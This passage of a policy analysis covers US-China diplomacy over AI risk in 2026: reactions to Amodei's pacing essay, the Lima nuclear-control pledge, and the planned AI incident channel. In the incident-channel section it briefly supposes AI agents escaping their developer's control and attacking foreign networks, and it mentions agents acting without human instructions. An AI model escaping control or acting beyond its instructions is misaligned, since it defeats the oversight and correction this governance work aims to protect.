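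Beijing was already angry about American AI policy when Amodei published, and had already threatened countermeasures if Washington used the copying dispute to suppress Chinese companies. According to Xinhua's Chinese report of the ministry's statement, the ministry also complained that certain American AI companies abuse their strong position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. It named no company, but Anthropic refuses to serve businesses with majority Chinese ownership, so Amodei, its chief executive, was a poor messenger. The ministry also said that the risks of large models were multiplying, and that China was willing to discuss them with the United States as an equal.

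China's response to the essay came from its foreign ministry. Reuters asked the ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, about the calls to slow down and about Amodei's view that a Chinese advantage would threaten American security. Guo replied in three sentences, without mentioning chips, that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts towards sound global governance of AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

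Many reports stopped at Guo's 14 September remark about fear-mongering. After the next day's press conference, Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and to say how China assessed AI's risks, including its possible use to make biological weapons. Guo replied that because AI was developing at incredible speed, it was all the more important to strengthen safeguards promptly and "prevent it from getting out of control", according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. He spoke in general terms about preventing abuse and misuse, and pointed out that the Chinese authorities had released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September.

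The rest of his answer was more familiar. He said that no country or company could solve the problem alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026).

The press was much harsher than the ministry. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. It then published three experts, whom Stan quotes:

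- Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, called the proposal inappropriate, groundless and hostile. Amodei accepted that pacing would eventually require China's cooperation, he said, and yet wanted to restrict its chips, computing power and models.
- Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.
- Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics research programme in Shenzhen, said that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company stops being an ordinary business and becomes "strategic infrastructure".

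Xiao and Sacks, on opposite sides of the Pacific, both suspected a businessman of using safety to hold back his competitors, though they had different competitors in mind.

Liu's remark is the most interesting of the three because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If Amodei is right about how much power AI will bring, other countries have to treat Anthropic as part of the American state, whatever the company wants. Beijing would then find it hard to take any proposal of his as a private citizen's advice.

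### The Security Council and Trump's post

On 23 September, Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI. The setting suited Beijing, since Guo had asked eight days earlier for the UN to take the lead. It was less promising for a slowdown, because the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution there, and Pakistan used the session to warn against safety measures that deny countries technology. The briefing did not require the United States or China to commit to anything.

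The next day, as he received Xi in Washington, Trump posted that China also wanted to leave AI as it was. He was presenting China as a government that agreed with him, rather than as a rival the United States had to outpace.

No Chinese official quoted in that fortnight put it that way, and Xi spent part of the same day calling for AI to stay under human control. The two accounts are compatible if Trump meant only that Xi had not asked for a limit on the speed of development, which Guo had not asked for either.

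### Denying the danger or rejecting the terms

The main answers differ most in how they treat the danger itself.

| Date | Speaker | Answer | Treatment of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Trump | The United States leads, and "whoever wins AI, wins" | Left aside |
| 13 September | Global Times | The essay is a "Cold War playbook" | Treated as cover for containing China |
| 14 September | Trump | Fears of AI destroying humanity are a "hoax" | Denied |
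| 14 September | Foreign ministry | Fear-mongering and confrontation help nobody | Unclear |
| 15 September | Foreign ministry | Safeguards must stop AI "getting out of control" | Admitted |
| 24 September | Trump | China also wants to leave AI as it was | Left aside |

On this evidence, Beijing rejected Amodei and his terms but accepted that there was a danger. "Fear-mongering" on its own could have meant that Amodei was exaggerating, which is presumably why Bloomberg asked again, but that reading is hard to defend after the second answer. Guo came closer to naming a catastrophic risk than Xi had, because Xi only called for human control, while Guo mentioned its failure. He didn't say how bad that failure might be, so his answer falls just short of the second step on the scale of acknowledgement.

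The difference between Guo's two answers calls for a little caution, because it followed the difference between the questions. He talked about confrontation when Reuters asked about American accusations against China, and about risk when Bloomberg asked about that. His remarks, made within about 24 hours, can be quoted selectively to show either that Beijing dismisses the danger or that it takes the danger seriously.

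The new version of the framework is better evidence than either answer. A committee cannot revise a classification of AI risks over a weekend, so the work must have begun long before Amodei published. China's minister of state security, who runs the country's main spy agency, had also recently called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, according to ABC News. By "security" he may have meant something closer to the party's own safety.

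Washington's answer was more mixed than Beijing's. Trump dismissed the idea that AI itself could destroy humanity as a "hoax" and spoke of winning as if the danger were irrelevant, while Sacks attacked the motive behind the call. The "hoax" remark is still consistent with the June block on two of Anthropic's models, because Trump was not dismissing the danger of foreign misuse.

Neither government said whether it would slow down if the other did. Trump talked about winning, and Guo talked about safeguards and multilateralism.

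### How much the chip demand mattered

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's problem to the Associated Press: if the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Amodei had no good answer. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he did not offer to ease the pressure if China slowed down, so on his terms China would give up speed and still be short of chips.

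The Global Times and its experts clearly cared about the restrictions, but it is less clear that the foreign ministry did. Guo didn't mention chips in his answer on 14 September, though he could easily have done so. *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, said that Amodei wanted to slow AI down because of fears about misuse, and that Musk and Altman agreed. It didn't mention his demands on chips or anything else he had written about China. If the government had wanted to make the chip controls the issue, it would probably have told Xinhua to include them.

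Beijing had other grounds for objecting. Amodei had promised that the United States would keep its lead under pacing, which is the kind of freeze that Chinese writers fear. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser complained that nobody could expect China to negotiate after being called authoritarian, a "grave danger" and militarily existential. The adviser cited a study in which hostile descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but conceded that the study was not about leaders. The American and Chinese leaders met 12 days after the essay and agreed to hold talks, so its language did not deter them.

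Bauschard thinks Amodei should consider how an overwhelming American lead would look to Chinese leaders. They could believe they had limited time to act, and he cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, a research group, which warned that they might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before that time ran out.

China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026), an opinion article published on 23 September, is the one piece of evidence about how the Chinese press treats a slowdown call when it ignores the terms. It described the appeal as a rare display of unity among Silicon Valley's leaders and said the question was how to develop and govern AI effectively, not whether to. The contrast with the far harsher "Cold War playbook" suggests that Amodei's terms caused much of the hostility. But state media had a good reason to be polite on the day before Xi's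 visit to the White House, and the article still preferred steering to braking, whereas Vice Premier Ding had said in Davos that brakes came first.

The chip demand probably explains the anger in the Chinese press better than the official position. If Amodei had left it out, the Global Times would have had less to quote and Guo might have sounded warmer, but little in Guo's second answer suggests he would have agreed to slow down.

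### What changed in November

Amodei (2026) did not soften his terms in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* restated the third step as an attempt by the United States to coordinate with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". In September he had written more vaguely of authoritarian governments and added that coordination might not be possible. This time he named China, dropped that qualification from his summary, and applauded the White House in a footnote for agreeing on an incident hotline with Beijing. He still thought stopping AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

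Most of the new essay is about American law. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and to set speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. His fifth principle was pacing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei answered the objection about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. He also backed three bills on chip controls.

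Amodei's later answer to the argument that the US can't slow down because of China was better than the one he gave in September. It let Americans start on safety laws without waiting for a treaty, and he admitted that fear of China had to be weighed against the danger of going too fast. His offer to Beijing had barely changed, though he was friendlier about talks and had added detail on the restrictions.

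By then Washington had turned only one half of his plan into a binding rule, the half that slows China. In September he had asked for a crackdown on Chinese companies that rent advanced chips abroad, and in November the Commerce Department issued a rule on the practice. There is no evidence that officials were following his advice, and they had their own reasons for closing that gap.

### What one episode can show

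Amodei does not speak for the United States, and he had no authority to offer to lift export controls or promise that American companies would slow down. China therefore had no American offer to reject in September. People who cite the episode as proof that Beijing would never slow down are treating an essay as a treaty proposal, as Beijing's newspapers more or less did.

The summit makes the replies harder to interpret, because either side might have chosen other words a month earlier or later. Both governments knew by 9 September that an AI dialogue was coming, since the Chinese commerce ministry referred that day to an agreement between the two presidents to hold one. The Chinese Foreign Ministry announced Xi's state visit on 21 September and promised to strengthen cooperation and manage differences. With a meeting so close, Trump had little to gain from admitting that the United States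 should slow down, and Xi's officials had good reason to appear responsible without making concessions.

The order of the replies is perhaps more informative than the wording. Trump first talked about winning, and the Chinese foreign ministry first talked about American hostility. The ministry discussed whether AI might get out of control only after a reporter asked a second question. The White House doesn't seem to have given a comparable second answer before the summit, although Trump signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies five days after it.

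A formal American offer of conditional pacing that also eased some chip restrictions would be a much better test, because Beijing could no longer object that the terms were only meant to hold China back.

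## What have the two governments agreed on AI, nuclear weapons and incidents?

Neither government has offered to slow its AI development, but they have reached some smaller agreements since 2023. In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also described a further understanding about military decisions.

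The Lima statement is the most specific of these, but it covers only one moment in a longer process.

### How a warning becomes a launch

*Nuclear command and control* means the people, procedures and systems that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. Governments keep the details secret, but the process has roughly five steps. AI could introduce an error at any of them.

1. Warning. Satellites look for the heat of missile engines, and radars track whatever is in flight. An AI system could mistake something harmless for a missile. Its designers would have no real nuclear attacks to train it on, only tests and simulations, and an unusual event might resemble neither.
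2. Assessment. Officers work out whether the warning is real, who is attacking and what the targets are. AI that combines sensor data with intelligence reports could present a guess as a firm conclusion, or interpret a military exercise as preparation for war.
3. Advice. Commanders brief the leader on the options. A planning tool could leave out a sensible option, such as waiting, or misjudge how the enemy would respond.
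4. Decision. In the United States the president alone can order a nuclear strike. In China the authority is thought to lie with the party's top leadership and the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A government could hand this step to a machine, or someone could use AI to deceive the leader, for instance with a fake message from the other side.
5. Transmission. Officers authenticate the order and send it to the crews who launch the weapons. AI that manages the network could delay or misdirect a message, including one that cancels the order. Attackers could also use AI to find a way into the network.

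AI could also make some of these steps safer. A missile launched from Asia takes about half an hour to reach the American mainland, and one launched from a submarine offshore could take half that time or less. Once officers had confirmed an attack, a president might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. Software that sorted the data faster would leave more time to think, and good software might raise fewer false alarms. Military planners therefore have legitimate reasons to use AI in the early steps, which a pledge about the final decision does not cover.

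People have caught serious errors while assessing warnings of an attack. In November 1979, American warning screens showed data from a training exercise as a large Soviet attack. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. If these officers had passed the warnings on as genuine, their leaders might have made a terrible decision even with full control over it.

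### Human control of a badly informed decision

This could happen with AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million. An AI warning system detects 99% of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one peaceful day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. Even with a system this accurate, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is only about 1%, because false alarms are so much more common than attacks.

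Suppose a second AI system with the same error rates also reports an attack. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 99%. If it uses the same sensor data and always repeats the first system's mistakes, the chance stays at about 1%. A president who hears only that two systems agree cannot tell which is the case. The president could keep human control over the decision, as the Lima statement requires, and still launch nuclear weapons because of a computer error.

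Diplomats already have wording that covers more of the process. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers warning, assessment and advice, and "executing" covers transmission. Congress added a similar provision to the defence act for 2025, which makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the checks on launch orders or the requirement for people to act before a weapon is used. These commitments still allow some use of AI in early warning, and an officer who approves whatever the computer reports would arguably satisfy them, but they do address the steps at which an error is most likely to begin.

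In a 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted by Lonergan, Chinese officials also warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and the escalation of conflicts. Such a miscalculation could happen even if no machine is allowed to launch a missile.

### California and Geneva

Biden and Xi first agreed to talks on AI when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after their governments signed the Bletchley Declaration. Each government mentioned future talks on AI in its *readout*, the summary it publishes after a diplomatic meeting. The leaders did not pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, although press reports had predicted that they would.

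The United States and China held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls them the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries and describes the outcomes as modest. The governments issued separate accounts rather than a joint statement. In these, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry.

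Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting "a mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and later at Anthropic, co-led the American delegation.

The staffing reflected different ideas of what the talks were for. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led Beijing's side, supported by the science ministry, the internet regulator and others. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat AI much as it had treated climate change, as an area where cooperation could steady the whole relationship. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If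 this is right, Beijing could count the Geneva talks as a success simply because they took place, but Washington needed them to produce results.

After China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, met US national security adviser Jake Sullivan in August 2024, a Chinese press release indicated that Beijing expected a second round of talks, as Geopolitechs reported in *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). No second round took place before Biden left office. The Geneva channel then disappeared, along with the State Department post whose holder had helped to lead it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes this mainly to how the Americans had staffed the channel, not to a dispute over AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had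 gone more than two years without an official dialogue, given how fast the technology was moving.

### What China refused in Seoul and accepted in Lima

In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "blueprint for action" on military AI at a summit in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it, although it had supported a more general text at the previous summit in The Hague. The blueprint included the broad formula about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions.

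Ten weeks later, on 16 November, Xi accepted a narrower statement in Lima, where he and Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the US readout quoted by Lonergan. The official Chinese summary included the same point. Both governments also promised to develop military AI prudently.

China gave little public explanation for staying out of the Seoul text. It may have objected to the extra words and been content once Biden dropped them, since it has been building up its early-warning system and might not want to limit the use of AI in it. But the Seoul text also covered many other military uses of AI, and China could have objected to some of those. Beijing may also have preferred to make its concession directly to Washington and get some diplomatic credit for it. *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of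 Commerce, reports Xi telling Biden that the two of them had brought dialogue and cooperation "back on track", and a joint position on nuclear weapons would have supported that claim.

The timing of Xi's agreement on AI and nuclear weapons is still impressive, because his diplomats were refusing to discuss nuclear weapons as such. China had suspended its arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 in protest at arms sales to Taiwan.

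Both governments have been less willing to join agreements that include other countries. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, calling for human control and oversight of systems that use it. The United States and Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In February 2026 neither the United States nor China signed the text from the next military AI summit, in Spain.

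The UN vote is awkward for Washington because the resolution resembled what the United States had promised in 2022. The Trump administration may have cared less about that promise than Biden had, or it may have accepted the principle but objected to countries without nuclear weapons telling it how to run its own arsenal. China's abstention was milder than a vote against, but, as in Seoul, Beijing avoided a commitment about the whole system.

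### The second "first dialogue"

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed this on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the two leading AI powers needed to work together to develop the technology and improve its governance, but gave no date or agenda.

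The talks began in September, when Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York offices, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Bessent said he wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to Lonergan.

The two countries had already held AI talks more than two years earlier, but some news reports called these the first. The mistake probably came from China's commerce ministry, whose spokesperson, He Yadong, said on 24 September that the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI *under the economic and trade consultation mechanism*, the regular talks at which they negotiate tariffs. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) put the claim in its headline and the qualification further down.

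The qualification shows that economic officials had taken over the subject. They meet often and can influence their leaders, so the new dialogue may last longer than the Geneva one did. But neither Bessent nor He Lifeng runs a nuclear force, and an argument over tariffs or chips could now interrupt talks about AI safety. The two militaries' separate working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss how to avoid misunderstanding and miscalculation, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026), which did not mention AI.

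At the Washington summit, Trump and Xi approved most of what their officials had prepared. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese readout was vaguer and kept the term "AI" instead of "super intelligence". Lonergan quotes it as saying that the two countries "can continue their dialogue on AI" and jointly prevent its misuse, and that AI must stay under human control.

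China confirmed the incident channel. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the agreement to both governments, along with a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but the White House did not publish its fact sheet until that night. Even then, the two governments had announced only plans to talk and to build a channel, which is not much of an agreement about AI itself.

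### What counts as an incident?

The channel is a *confidence-building measure*, a voluntary, non-binding step that reduces misunderstanding between rivals. The best-known example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slowly their messages travelled. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other of any accidental or unauthorised event that might cause a nuclear explosion.

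A similar warning could be useful with AI. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents escaped its developer's control and began attacking Chinese telephone networks. Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might well assume that the US government had ordered it. A prompt message from Washington admitting the accident and explaining how to recognise the agents could prevent retaliation and help China defend itself. Bessent wants either side to be able to send such warnings about its own models.

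Neither government has explained what would count as serious enough to report. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements also did not settle who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A threshold based on damage would have excluded the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, because the agents caused little, while one based on AI systems acting without human instructions would have included it.

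Before the November round, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, identified the same gaps in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wrote that the two sides needed shared definitions of "major risk" and of a serious loss of control. They also had to agree which incidents to report, how quickly and in how much detail, and what should happen to a government that failed to report one. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that the September talks had been too short for specifics, which both sides planned to discuss in November.

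These demands are sensible, and tougher than anything either government has announced. A penalty for not reporting would make a voluntary channel closer to mandatory. The account also called for more countries to take part, as Beijing usually does. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, said in it that California might act first while Washington was slow. However, a state cannot report incidents to Beijing on behalf of the United States.

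The developer of an AI model will usually be the first to notice that the model has misbehaved. In the United States, companies' promises to tell the government about such problems are voluntary, and officials are still building the system for receiving the reports. If a company waited three days to tell Washington about a problem, US officials could not use a hotline to warn Beijing about it during that time.

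A crisis call also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China declined. American officials have complained for years that Beijing treats crisis calls as a favour to grant when relations are good. Kelly and colleagues argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. This seems right, because officials are more likely to take a call from someone they already know.

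### What the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) presented the speech as a promise of both cooperation and continued competition.

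The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne. Later in the interview he said that no major military operation should be launched without human involvement.

Bessent's three versions differ considerably. Involving a person in *any* military decision made with AI would restrict small autonomous drones that choose their own targets, which both armed forces are developing. Involving a person in launching a *major operation* would restrict almost nothing, because no general would let software start an invasion. The last version is the weakest, but it is also the most natural reading of an unscripted interview.

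China's readout confirms none of them. In Xinhua's account of the meeting, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own view, but describes a planned action plan for the wider relationship as agreed by both sides. Trump was less specific the same day, saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

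Bessent was in Shenzhen and had little reason to invent an agreement. Xi may well have said something about military AI that Chinese officials then included under "human control". Still, it is hard to hold one government to an understanding that only the other has described. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the key sentence. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

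On the same day, Trump and Xi met President Vladimir Putin, and the three signed a declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, according to the text in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The declaration doesn't mention AI. Trump and Xi had an obvious opportunity to add the Lima sentence, which would have brought Russia into the pledge and committed Trump to it by name.

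It is also unclear whether the November exchange on AI took place. If it means a working session of officials under the SI Dialogue, neither government seems to have announced one by the end of the month. *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026), a commentary published by the Chinese business magazine Caixin on 24 November, discussed what the two countries should talk about next. A photo caption beside it still described the next dialogue as set for November, which suggests that the dialogue was not widely known to have happened, though the caption may just have repeated what the leaders agreed in September. Officials could have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the White House could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange.

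| Date | Occasion | Result | Difference between the two accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Biden and Xi in California | Plan for government talks on AI | None of substance |
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | First official AI dialogue | Each side stressed its own complaint |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | None of substance |
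| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | Plan for a new AI dialogue | None of substance |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | SI Dialogue and incident channel | American account more specific |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Human involvement in major military decisions, according to Bessent | No mention of the military in China's account |

### Why this was easier than slowing down

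The pledge on nuclear weapons did not require either country to give up a lead. A government gains nothing it cares about by letting software launch its missiles, and its leader loses the most important power of the office. Xi has spent years concentrating authority in the party and himself, so he has even less reason than an American president to hand this decision to a machine.

Each country also benefits from keeping a human in charge of its nuclear launch decision, whatever the other does. In the earlier example of two governments choosing whether to race or pace, each was tempted to race because it might win, but neither would win an accidental nuclear war. If China automated its launch decision, the United States would be in more danger, and automating its own would only add to that danger. The two leaders therefore promised each other something they already wanted to do.

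The pledge may have been a slightly bigger concession for Xi than for Biden, because China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and more reason to worry about a surprise attack. A country that fears losing its leaders in such an attack might want a system that retaliates without them. The Soviet Union built something close to this, known as Perimeter, although people apparently still had to take the last step.

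The pledge also did not require inspection, which rivals usually resist. Compliance would have been hard to check anyway, because satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software that advises a general. No company stood to lose revenue, because a rule about launch decisions does not affect anything AI companies sell to the public. A slowdown in frontier AI, by contrast, would hurt some of the most valuable companies in the world.

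China's usual objection to nuclear agreements doesn't apply to a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Beijing has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals because the United States and Russia have far more weapons, Reuters reported. But keeping humans in control is equally demanding for a small arsenal and a large one, so nobody can complain that the promise freezes an unfair balance, as Chinese writers do about pacing.

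The incident channel is a harder case because a government that reports an incident has to admit that one of its companies lost control of a model, and the details might reveal what the model can do. The rival could use those details for propaganda or to improve its own systems. This may be why Washington and Beijing agreed within weeks to create the channel but had still not published its rules two months later.

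### Criticisms and replies

These agreements are easy to criticize because they include no verification, leave their main terms undefined, and have not required either side to do anything unpleasant. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, a US group, gave a typical reaction to the Shenzhen nuclear declaration, telling Reuters that it was positive but that "we need much more than rhetoric".

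Lonergan accepts most of the facts behind such criticism. The dialogue and the channel would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance between them, and they have no enforcement or verification. But she thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control. They are confidence-building measures, meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The Cold War shows that such measures can be worth having between countries that remain enemies.

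This answers the complaint about verification well for the incident channel. Nobody needs to verify a warning in advance, and a government that receives a false one will soon find out. The answer is weaker for the nuclear pledge. If American planners cannot tell whether China has kept humans in charge, the pledge gives them little reassurance in a crisis, when they would need it.

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more optimistic about addressing AI and nuclear weapons together than separately. The traditional nuclear treaties are in poor condition. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and a conference to review the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ended in May without consensus. But interest in controlling military AI is growing, so Perry World House (2026) proposes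 using that momentum to reduce nuclear risks, with measures that Beijing might accept.

Its researchers also answer two common objections to AI agreements. The first is that AI changes too fast for diplomats to regulate. They reply that armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply to systems that will keep changing for years, not months. The second is that private companies control the technology. They argue that this can help because commercial testing standards are already partly public, and governments can refer to them in an agreement without exposing secret programmes.

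The second reply suggests making the vague terms more precise. "Human control" could mean, for example, that any AI used in early warning has passed a published test for false alarms, and that officers must check its conclusion against a sensor it doesn't use. That would address the risk of two systems repeating the same mistake, without either government having to show the other its software. Nobody has publicly proposed such a text, and military early-warning systems are much more secret than chatbots.

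Perry World House researchers write that governments could disavow letting a machine launch a nuclear weapon on its own relatively easily, but "have not yet made formal commitments" to renounce it. They evidently do not count a sentence in the Lima readouts as a formal commitment. Asia Society, by contrast, calls Lima the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries have reached. Both descriptions are fair, because Biden and Xi agreed on exact wording but did not sign anything, and Biden's successor has not had to repeat it.

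The hardest criticism to answer is that neither side has sacrificed anything, and some supporters make little effort to answer it. Brookings has held unofficial talks with Tsinghua University for seven years, and in its *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman said that these talks rest on "mutual interest" and not on "mutual trust". Each government cooperates because it expects to benefit, so one would expect neither to sacrifice anything. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks gave officials ideas to draw on. In a separate Brookings publication, *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026), an American and a Chinese author each suggest next steps on acceptable uses of AI in national security.

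Edelman's point supports the talks but limits what one can infer from them. If both governments agreed only because they had to give up nothing, their agreement is poor evidence of how they would treat a proposal that required them to give something up, such as pacing. The Lima statement belongs at step 2 on the scale of acknowledgement, because both governments endorsed a sentence about a plainly catastrophic danger. But it concerns the military use of AI, and neither leader had to admit that AI might escape human control by itself.

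Some experts hope that easy agreements will lead to harder ones. Before the September talks, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that results would probably be limited but that a channel for sharing observations and monitoring incidents would be an important starting point. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also a think tank, added that Chinese officials were worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. A working channel would give them an opportunity to raise that concern.

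The record since 2023 only modestly supports this hope. Biden and Xi agreed to talk, and about a year later they reached a shared position on nuclear weapons. The channel then lapsed, and the two governments didn't hold another first meeting until September 2026, with different officials and a new name for the technology. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make useful progress there without slowing AI development if they named the people who will answer the incident channel and published the same sentence about military decisions in both languages.

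## Is admitting the risk treated as a weakness?

Trump and Xi agreed to create an incident channel without either saying publicly that AI might escape human control and cause a catastrophe. One explanation is that leaders keep such worries to themselves because they think admitting them looks weak and would show the rival that their government is frightened and perhaps expects to lose. But a government might also speak up or keep quiet for other reasons, and each explanation predicts something different.

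| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Admission looks weak | Leaders say less in public than in private, and rivals exploit any warning | Leaders warn freely and pay no price |
| Admission wins prestige when it costs nothing | Many warnings at international events and few binding rules | Leaders pass up free opportunities to warn |
| Domestic politics and industry decide | Positions change with elections and lobbying | Positions follow the gap with the rival |
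| Leaders don't believe in the danger | Denial in public and no preparation in private | Costly preparation for loss of control |

More than one of these can be true of the same government. A president might doubt the danger and also worry about looking timid.

### What a rival can learn from a warning

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it takes no effort or sacrifice to send, commits the sender to nothing and can't be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative when both sides want the same thing. A driver who signals a left turn, for example, has no reason to lie. Governments competing over AI do have a reason, because each would like the other to slow down, whether or not it plans to slow down itself. This holds even in the stag-hunt version of the earlier worked example, where a government that races still does better if its rival paces. Even a government that thought AI perfectly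 safe would therefore gain by persuading its rival that AI was dangerous, and because the rival knows this, it discounts the warning.

Costly signals are harder to dismiss. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways of sending them. A government can *sink costs* by accepting a loss up front, for instance by keeping a finished model off the market. Or it can *tie its hands* by making it harder to back out later, for instance by passing a safety law that only the legislature can repeal. Neither government has done much of either because of catastrophic AI risk.

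A government's warning about AI may also reveal how strong it feels. In July 2026, after news broke that Washington wanted to discuss AI with Beijing, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had just formed with 28 countries in Shanghai. A Global Times commentary on 26 July said Chinese models were now competing with those of Anthropic and OpenAI and that "the United States' panic makes sense". It argued that Washington no longer expected to eliminate China as a competitor and was trying to make its remaining advantage last.

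Chinese analysts can reasonably treat a US request for talks as evidence, though not proof, that Washington is anxious about its lead. Suppose they start out thinking it equally likely that Washington is anxious or confident. If an anxious Washington would ask for talks 80% of the time and a confident one 40% of the time, the request should raise their estimate that it is anxious from 50% to 67%. These numbers are illustrative.

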